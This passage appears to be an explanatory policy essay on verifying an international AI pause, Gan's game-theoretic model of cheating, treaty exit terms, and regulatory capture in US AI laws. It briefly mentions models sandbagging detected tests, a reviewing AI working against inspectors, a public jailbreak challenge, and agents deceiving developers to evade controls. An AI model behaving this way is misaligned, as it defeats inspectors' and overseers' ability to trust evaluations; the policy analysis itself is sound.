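Inspectors could check what declared chips are doing by having the operator list every job, then rerunning some of the jobs to see whether the results match. If 1 per cent of the entries are false, inspectors who rerun 100 jobs at random have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry, and those who rerun 300 have a 95 per cent chance. Inspectors could also fit slow network cables between the chips to hinder training, which with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

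Chips that report reliably on their own use would make much of this easier. Scher and colleagues expect the technology to take two to five more years to develop. Until it is ready, they would either keep inspectors on site or have the chips switched off. Armies and intelligence services would dislike having foreign inspectors in their data centres, so the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. But a government would be most likely to hide a project at those sites.

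People can reveal what technical monitoring misses. The draft would protect whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families. This matters because an engineer in a secret programme may be outsiders' only source of information about it. Interviews are less reliable because a researcher's own government could sit in, supposedly to prevent misconduct, and the researcher might then say very little.

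### Why research is harder to monitor

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but a researcher can often test a new idea on a handful. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft agreement would let anyone keep an unmonitored cluster twice that size. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

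Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a bigger computer. If it used a declared data centre, inspectors could review the training code and ask where an unfamiliar method had come from. Also, probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and governments could keep track of where many of them work.

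A ban could be useful even if it didn't stop everyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a threefold gain in efficiency would take ten years instead of one, even at 10 per cent.

This argument becomes much weaker once AI can do the research itself. A government can interview human researchers and notice their job changes and conference activity, but it can't monitor copies of a model in these ways. A violator who has the model then needs only chips to do the research. Inspectors could scan the workloads on declared chips for signs of banned research, but users might disguise it. The scans would also have to cover nearly every relevant cluster, because running a model takes relatively few chips.

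Scher lists 28 possible measures and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. At companies known to have the necessary skills, AI could review all the code and show inspectors only the suspicious parts, which would help protect trade secrets. But someone would have to make sure the reviewing AI was competent, hard to fool and not working against the inspectors.

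Inspectors could also test finished models, since an unexplained gain in capability would suggest that someone had broken the rules. But they could test only the models they had access to, and a model that detected the test might perform below its ability.

Some of the measures would also be unpleasant to live under. Researchers at high-risk organisations might have to work in secure rooms, without their own phones, on computers that record what they do. Scher warns that a government could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

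### How an agreement would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, germ warfare, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none that set out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had succeeded. Their exit terms mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early. An AI agreement has more need of conditions for ending once it has succeeded, because people would lose the benefits of better AI for every year it lasted too long.

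Finke thinks a good condition should reflect the real level of danger, be verifiable, leave countries some freedom and have a precedent that worked. A condition that does all of this is hard to find. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not show whether AI has become safe. A year without serious accidents is also weak evidence of safety, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident.

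A technical test would address the danger more directly, but developers would have a strong incentive to pass it without removing the danger. Finke describes a company that paid testers to make its model produce harmful answers. In 3,000 hours, none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Another possible condition for lifting the limits is that governments set up a single global AI project, which would end the race between companies. But countries may never have cooperated that closely, and if the project needed a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

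Finke therefore recommends deciding later on the conditions for relaxing the limits. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave the agreement with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken so far to build a frontier data centre. Finke wants this exit in case a country that hasn't joined starts to catch up.

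The two designs have different defaults if the parties deadlock. Finke's limits seem to expire after five years, whether or not AI is any safer. The limits drafted by Scher and colleagues would continue, even if AI had become safe and only one of the two council members still objected to lifting them. A government should prefer the open-ended limits if it mainly fears superintelligence, and the five-year limits if it mainly fears permanent stagnation.

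### Gan's model of a secret advance

Verification is useful only if a country that detects cheating still has time to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much time it would have and how that changes during a pause.

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower, and the follower starts six months behind. It makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Suppose the leader stops. If *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month, then the gap shrinks by *a* + *δG* a month. With *a* and *δ* constant, the follower catches up after

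*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

where *G* is the gap at the moment the leader stops.

If diffusion at first provides four-fifths of the follower's progress, *δG*/*a* is 4, and a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. It lasts longer than six months because the follower has less to copy as it catches up, and eventually has only its own research to rely on. The result depends heavily on diffusion, since a follower that did all its own research at a steady speed would close the same lead in six months.

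If both countries agree to pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep building data centres. In the full model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it restarts after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. An inspection system that took ten months to detect cheating would therefore catch a restart at the beginning of the pause in time, but not one a year later.

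Gan then asks whether each country would prefer to comply. The payoffs are invented, with the leader's first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race if there is no monitoring. If a country cheats and is caught in time, its rival restarts and both are back in the race, which is worth 1.0. If it isn't caught in time, it gets 3.2. When the probability of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better than complying once *p* reaches about 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they are far from certain to detect it.

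Keeping the same 32 per cent chance with a shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, each country pays about 10.3 divided by the response time in months for monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5, and the agreement works only while the response time is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

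| Month of the pause | Time to respond (months) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

### What the 18.9 months depend on

The number changes a great deal with the inputs, and Gan does not present it as a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

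| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart after detecting cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | It never starts |
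| The time to respond to cheating by the leader also shrinks from 12 months | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control, which help determine the payoffs. The example also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Real inspectors would sometimes raise one, and a government that restarted its programme in response would end the pause even though no one had broken the agreement.

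The most questionable assumption is that a cheating follower wins as soon as it passes the leader's frozen level. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that observed the full 36-month pause while the follower cheated from the start would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. A temporary lead could still be valuable, for example in a war, but then the result depends on what a country could do with a few months' advantage.

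The figures for how much a pause reduces the risk are no firmer. If the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario is 80 per cent when both countries race and 7 per cent when they take a two-year mutual pause with safety research. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance with the same pause is 79 per cent.

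The general warning is more convincing than the number. As long as both countries keep adding chips they could use for research, each will have less time to react, even if a pause leaves the gap unchanged. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the example allows, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or some other way of gaining time. The draft agreement already provides another way by letting the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Chip makers might dislike this, but it would directly slow the growth in computing power that shortens the response time.

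### Where governments stand

As of December 2026, no government with a leading AI industry has agreed to such a slowdown. President Trump, who promised at the UN to encourage superintelligence, refuses to slow American developers. But after he met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported.

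A channel like this doesn't limit training runs, but it is close to how Scher and colleagues imagine the process starting. In their version, the two countries first issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then set up secure lines between officials and warn each other of large training runs. Binding limits come only after the countries have tested ways to verify them. Arms control has often developed in this order, though Scher and colleagues worry that delay will leave more chips to find and more capable models to control.

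Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would include more countries but require less of them, and it would not limit the pace of development. It could still help prepare for a stricter treaty, because the people who carry out its independent checks on developers would gain experience they could later use as inspectors. Britain can also present the compact to the American and Chinese governments together at the G20.

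Chinese critics object that pacing would protect American dominance. This objection has merit if a pause freezes each country in its current position, as in Gan's model, because the leading country would keep its lead. It would be even harder to persuade the Chinese government to accept Amodei's plan to slow American labs while cutting off China's access to chips.

The common ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, would bar both countries from training models with more than 10²⁴ operations. They list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback. Even so, American companies could keep running the stronger models they had already built. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for access to those models, or for a limit on their use, in return for accepting the ceiling.

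### Who would write the annexes

The draft agreement leaves much of its substance to technical annexes that are still to be written. Somebody has to define an AI chip, list the factories and machines to watch, choose the monitoring methods and decide how to certify that a chip has been destroyed. The technical body would also keep a list of approved training methods, which would determine who could train anything above 10²² operations.

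The draft gives the technical body power over many of these details but does not specify who would write the first version. The two governments would probably have to borrow people from chip makers and frontier labs, since few others know how a large cluster works. A small change in the wording could greatly benefit their employers. For example, if the limit for unmonitored clusters fell from 16 H100s to eight, a university with 12 would have to move them to a declared facility, while a large cloud company that already ran such a facility would be barely affected.

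Countries without frontier developers would have no vote on the council, but they could request inspections, suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and send a representative to the division that interprets the research bans. The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, and the amendment would bind every country in the agreement. By contrast, an amendment to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty binds only the countries that ratify it.

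Staying out would also be difficult. A country that refused to join normally could not buy AI chips from members, and its data centres could become targets if it seemed to be building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because it can act quickly and reflects who leads in AI. They expect that other powerful countries may negotiate seats. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have a strong case, since one Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips and one Taiwanese company makes about 90 per cent of those chips. Most other countries have nothing comparable to bargain with, though Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence could kill people there too.

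Giving every member a veto would create the opposite problem. Finke assumes an agreement between 33 countries, China and the members of NATO. If each were 98 per cent likely to accept a proposed condition for relaxing the limits, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be only about 51 per cent. The IAEA avoids both extremes with a board of 35 countries. The outgoing board chooses 13 of them, mainly for their nuclear expertise, and the full membership elects the other 22.

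## How incumbents could capture the process

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers public rules, or the officials who apply them, towards its own interests and away from the public's. Even a small change in the wording of a law or treaty can be worth a great deal to one company. Critics accused Anthropic of regulatory capture long before the July letter. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the company had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

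### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation themselves, because governments can give them subsidies, fixed prices and protection from new competitors. Part of his evidence was that American states in the early 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for lorries where lorries threatened the railways' short-haul business.

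The public often lets incumbents shape rules in their own favor because each person loses so little. If a rule cost 100 million AI users $10 a year each and split the $1 billion equally among five labs, hardly any user would spend a day fighting it, but each lab would have $200 million a year to defend. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape AI rules for this reason. He would rather have courts apply general law on harm and fraud, which no single industry wrote.

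Companies in the same industry can also use rules against each other. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from an increase in its own costs if its rivals' costs rise more. For example, a rule might add $1 to a big lab's cost per subscription and $4 to a small rival's. If the rival raises its price by $4, the big lab can do the same and earn $3 more per subscription. But this works only if small rivals set the market price. If the big labs compete mostly with each other, they will lose much of the gain to that competition.

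Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) distinguishes a broad meaning of capture, any influence of special interests on the state, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. Both could apply to pacing. A lab might influence Congress while Congress is writing the law, or the agency later deciding whether to block M.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought people alleged regulatory capture too easily. Their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) sets a three-part standard of proof. The accuser has to give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy shifted from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

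It is difficult to establish what the public interest is in AI regulation. Somebody who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone will see a strict licence as serving the public interest, while somebody who thinks the danger is small will see the same licence as protecting incumbents. Disagreements about capture therefore often stem from disagreements about how dangerous AI is.

Carpenter and Moss also ask whether the public would be better off with no rule. Suppose a captured pacing law costs customers $10 billion a year in lost competition, but cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The law reduces expected disaster losses by $20 billion a year, so it is still worth having, though an uncaptured version would be better.

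### Why support for a rule proves little

Companies that want to hurt their rivals might support a pacing law, but so might companies that sincerely fear their own products. Suppose 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second would support it. If you initially thought a company was equally likely to belong to either group, its support should raise your estimate that it wants to hurt its rivals from 50 per cent to only 57 per cent.

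The details of what a company supports are much more informative. If half of the selfish companies but only a tenth of the sincere ones would draft a clause that hurt rivals without making anyone safer, finding such a clause in the company's draft would raise the estimated chance that it is selfish to 87 per cent.

Both motives can also coexist. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that regulators could do more with the powers they already have. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

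The American Conservative compares the alliance to "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

In 2009, Philip Morris similarly supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from Marlboro, the leading brand. Public health groups also supported the law, because the same limits might stop teenagers from starting to smoke. Philip Morris's motive is weak evidence about whether those groups were right.

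Sacks has interests of his own, since he is a venture capitalist and investors in start-ups gain from rules that spare start-ups. That doesn't make his argument wrong, any more than Amodei's shares in Anthropic make Amodei's argument wrong.

A better approach is to look for evidence of capture in each of the places where it could happen:

| Channel | What would suggest capture | What would count against it |
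|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance costs | Incumbents oppose a cheaper rule that would protect the public equally well | Incumbents accept duties that grow with their size |
| Choice of threshold | An incumbent gets the line moved to catch a rival or miss its own model, with no safety reason | The line follows tested danger, even when it catches the incumbent |
| Technical information | The agency repeats the company's findings, and independent tests later contradict them | The agency finds dangers that the company missed or hid |
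| Movement of staff | Officials are more lenient towards companies that later hire them | Officials who later join companies are as strict as their colleagues |
| A freeze on the current ranking | A company supports a limit while it leads and opposes the same limit when it falls behind | The leader accepts a limit that lets others catch up |

### Fixed compliance costs

Some compliance work costs about the same whatever the company's size. A lab has to write a safety framework, run the required tests and employ people who can answer the regulator. Suppose this comes to $20 million a year.

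| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | With an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $47 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $20 million | 100% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the cost would be negligible for the largest company but would consume all of the smallest company's revenue. The exemption protects the smallest company but creates a sudden jump in costs at $500 million in revenue. A company that makes 10 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue would see its profit fall from about $50 million to $30 million when it crossed that threshold, and would need $700 million in revenue to get back to $50 million. It might therefore stop growing, split in two, or sell itself to a lab that already meets the rules, which would make the market more concentrated.

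Delay is another fixed cost. In August 2026, Sacks called the plan for a federally supervised testing body a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture". A start-up with only one product that spends $2 million a month would lose $6 million during a three-month wait, while an established lab could keep selling its previous model.

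Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, offers a way to avoid both the burden and the step. He borrows from banking rules, under which banks with riskier assets need more capital, and would scale a lab's duties to a measure he calls effective compute-at-risk:

compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is a model's effective training compute, *A* is how far it can act by itself, and *R* is how many people and systems it reaches. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A frontier model with 10²⁷ operations and an *A* and *R* of 1 would score 10²⁷. A start-up's model with 10²⁵ operations, half the autonomy and a hundredth of the reach would score 5 × 10²², which is 20,000 times lower.

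Mehta designed this scaling for models that labs use internally, but it could also apply to models they sell. He wants to spare small and open-source projects from heavy compliance and put the greatest burden on labs whose failure would endanger the whole industry. But somebody has to estimate *A* and *R*, and the company being measured knows the most about both.

### Sacks's objection to the threshold

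On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his five principles, Sacks objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported him saying that leading models now take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, so the rules would apply to smaller firms and independent developers. Richer labs could absorb the cost more easily. He had argued earlier that small, specialized models compete with the big labs by being cheaper and faster, so burdening small models would protect the labs' most expensive products.

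In October, Sacks wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The word "eventually" is important, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The final training run, leaving out staff and earlier experiments, would then cost:

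| Training operations | Cost of the run | A $20 million compliance cost as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | 144% |
| 10²⁶ | $139 million | 14% |
| 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | 1.4% |

In the top row, compliance would cost more than the training itself, which supports Sacks. The bottom row supports a common reply to critics, that frontier training is already so expensive that compliance costs hardly matter, since anyone who can pay $1.4 billion for a training run can find another $20 million. If computing per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the 10²⁵ run would cost about $5 million after three years, and many more companies could cross the threshold.

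In a November essay quoted by Hot Air (2026), Amodei answers that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". The June plan supports him on this point, because it exempted developers with low AI revenue and research spending. If the October draft kept that exemption, most start-ups would be exempt for years. If the draft dropped it, Sacks is right about the draft, whatever Anthropic intended.

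The law could also burden small companies that customize existing models. A small company often starts with a model somebody else trained and spends a few thousand dollars adapting it to a use such as insurance claims. If the original took 10²⁶ operations and the law counts them towards the adapted version, the small company would be regulated as a frontier developer. A sensible law would count only the new training, unless there was a great deal of it.

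Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ would answer Sacks's objection, but it could also suit the incumbents. Labs with efficient training methods might build very dangerous models just below the threshold, and a company that expected to do so would have good reason to sympathise publicly with start-ups. To check a threshold for signs of capture, we would need to know which models fall on each side of it and who asked for it.

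### Open-weight models

A pacing law could hurt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even if it never mentioned them. A lab that keeps a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and switch the model off, but a developer who has published the weights cannot. The waiting period would be especially difficult for open-weight developers. Anyone could use a downloaded model to help build a better one as soon as it was released, so the developer would have to hold back the whole release for 60 to 90 days, while a closed lab could start selling immediately.

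The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the biggest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, and raises the possibility that they are the regulations' real target. As an example of their value, it reports that Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open model, to investigate the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked broad questions about cybersecurity. Some Chinese open-weight models are also up to 30 times cheaper than American ones, according to Hot Air.

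Safety is also a serious reason to treat open-weight models differently from closed ones. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. An open-weight model may therefore deserve stricter limits than a closed one of the same ability.

A fair rule would be based on how much harm a model could do once someone had removed its safeguards. Blocking an open model that could greatly help someone make a biological weapon would be easy to defend, but blocking one that added nothing to what people could already download would be much harder to justify. If incumbents had lobbied to block a model of the second kind, that would be good evidence of capture.

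### Control of technical information

Even an agency that wanted to be independent might have to rely on the labs for its facts. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks why the government would judge AI safety any better than the people who build it. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have decades of experience with crashes and side effects, but Amodei admits that "we still only understand a tiny fraction" of what happens inside the models. This is a strong argument against trusting an agency's confident verdicts, but a weak one for leaving the decision to the companies, since by the same admission they don't understand their models well either.

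A company can mislead an agency without saying anything false by reporting only its favourable test results. Suppose a model is slightly too dangerous to approve, but each version of a test has a 10 per cent probability of showing it below the danger threshold by chance. If the company runs 20 versions, it has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one reassuring result. An agency that sees only that result will approve the model, though it probably wouldn't if it saw all 20.

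Labs could also send regulators more information than they can review. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in 2010 how companies can gain control over an agency's decisions by burying it in technical detail. An agency with ten analysts and 50,000 pages of test records to review might rely on the lab's own summary.

To detect capture here, somebody would have to retest a sample of models without the lab's help. If the agency's errors were random, it would probably need more staff or better methods. If they nearly always favoured the lab, capture would be a more likely explanation, though the agency might just have believed what the lab told it.

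### Staff who move between companies and regulators

An official who hopes to work for a lab may not want to upset it. Research on American patent examiners suggests that such hopes sometimes influence decisions. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers.

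The prospect of a private-sector job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, and found that those who later joined firms that defend clients against the agency had generally been tougher in court. One explanation is that these firms want to hire skilled lawyers, and winning difficult cases demonstrates skill.

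AI testing may resemble patent examination more than litigation, where a lawyer's victories are public. An examiner's leniency towards one firm is hard for anyone else to notice. If regulators published their reasons for approving a model, a talented official would have more to gain from being rigorous. Leniency would still be hard to prove statistically in a small agency, where perhaps three people leave for labs each year.

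Influence can also spread without any job offer, in ways that a ban on changing jobs would not affect. The legal scholar James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture. He argues that financial regulators came to share the banks' views partly because they moved in the same circles as bankers and admired them. AI safety researchers are also a small community, and many of them would probably take a worry more seriously from a respected friend at a lab than from a stranger.

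### Freezing the current ranking

A pause could be worth a lot to the company that is ahead when it starts. If being ahead brings in an extra $500 million a month and a challenger is about to take the lead, a 90-day freeze is worth about $1.5 billion to the leader. A law that exempted every model finished before it took effect would let the leader keep selling its best model while stopping the challenger from finishing a better one.

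Anthropic would not obviously be the winner. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. Some critics think this is why Amodei wrote his essay, and that he wants the law to hold Google back while Anthropic catches up. Others accuse him of wanting to protect Anthropic's lead. Either motive could explain almost anything he proposed, so it helps to look at what the company has given up.

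Sacks suggested a test of this kind in September. He told Amodei and Altman to slow down if the unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Refusing, he wrote, would show that they were making "just another bid for regulatory capture" or playing election politics. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post.

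By that test, Anthropic has done reasonably well. It delayed its next model and put new frontier releases on hold. InfoCom reported that dozens of its technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others are due to follow. One sceptic quoted by Hot Air says the company missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. Outsiders can't rule that out, but by moving so many people, the company would be giving up a lot of other work just to keep up a pretence.

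The test is also a little unfair, because the coordination problem gives even a sincere company a reason not to slow down alone.

### Capture that keeps the rules weak

An industry can also capture a regulator by making sure the rules hardly restrict it, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. A lab might prefer a weak federal law to no law, because the weak law could override stricter state laws, reassure customers and help the lab defend itself in court after an accident.

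A single number could weaken a pacing law, such as the $1 billion damage threshold in Anthropic's October draft. A company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", TechSpot reported. If a lab's tests suggested that a model could cause between $200 million and $2 billion in damage, the lab's lawyers could argue about the estimate for months while customers used the model.

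Amodei's November outline would leave more room for other checks, since states could pass stricter laws and injured people could still sue. These terms are hard to explain if Anthropic only wants weak rules. But the October draft was much narrower. Amodei may have changed his mind between the two, or the company may ask for less in private than in public.

Sacks accuses the labs of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability", so that a company whose model had passed the government's tests could avoid paying for the harm it did. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather have liability discipline the companies than an approval regime, and notes that Europe's strict product liability rules apply from 9 December. Amodei does not want approval to shield companies from liability either, so he and Sacks are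 closer on this point than their arguments suggest.

Exemptions for start-ups can make it harder to keep the rules strong, because a large lab could exploit them by training a model through a small subsidiary or a partner it funds. Lawmakers could close that loophole with a clause that counts the revenue and computing power of connected companies together. If incumbents praised the exemptions but opposed the clause, it would be a fairly clear sign that they cared more about the loophole than about start-ups.

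## Who has written the rules so far

Several governments have already made rules for frontier developers, so we can check the suspicion of regulatory capture against real cases. A bill's history shows what its sponsor first proposed and what remained after amendments. To show that a company caused a change, we need evidence such as a letter asking for it or a lawmaker crediting the company, because a change that followed a complaint might have had another cause.

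### SB 1047 and the veto

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols before training, a way to shut the model down completely and an outside auditor. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and created a state board to keep the rules up to date.

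OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic's influence on it is well documented. The company asked for amendments in July 2024, and Wiener accepted several and publicly acknowledged its part. The amendments weakened the bill, and one stopped the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

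Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Several prominent California Democrats in Congress had also voiced concerns, according to The Hill. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so narrow coverage was probably not his main concern. Its duties were lighter than the vetoed bill's, which better explains his change of mind. He had also asked for more evidence, which Bommasani and colleagues' report supplied in June 2025.

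### What SB 53 lost on the way

Wiener tailored SB 53 to win Newsom's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). The Assembly committee listed the cuts that followed and wrote that their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". These were some of them:

| Provision | Earlier in 2025 | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
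| Revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state's emergency office |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

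The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it. The committee did not match each cut to a group, and a trade association's letter does not show which members wanted what. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). After Newsom signed it, an OpenAI spokesperson praised the law as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

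The higher revenue threshold helped companies earning between $100 million and $500 million a year. An incumbent trying to keep challengers out would have wanted the lower one. The smaller penalty mostly helped the largest companies, because $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the new threshold but only about 0.002 per cent for one with $47 billion. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused harm could have faced a first-offence penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of its training compute, or about $14 million on a $139 million training run.

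Lawmakers also narrowed the list of incidents developers must report, mostly to those that cause actual harm. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did little damage, so it would probably be reportable only under the clause on deception. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents might meet that test, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived anyone.

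California's SB 53 and Anthropic's October draft of a federal bill both define catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the threshold to determine which dangers a company has to describe, while the draft would have used it to determine which models the government could block. Even if the threshold is reasonable for disclosure, it may be much too high for blocking a model.

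### New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. In June 2025, the legislature passed a version that would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. An office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

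Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the original bill, and this may have caused the change. But Hochul could also point to a law that another Democratic governor had signed and the industry had accepted. Once California had settled for disclosure, companies could ask New York for the same terms on grounds of consistency. This gives them a good reason to concentrate their lobbying on the first state to pass a law.

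### Illinois brings back the audits

In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which includes an audit requirement much like the one California had cut. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The auditor would report any significant breaches, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials could read the full report, and the public would get a summary.

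OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which counts against the idea that large labs always try to weaken rules. The bill's revenue threshold also spares smaller competitors. But the auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed the law and its own safety framework, and the company can weaken that framework. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system.

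### California's laws of 2026

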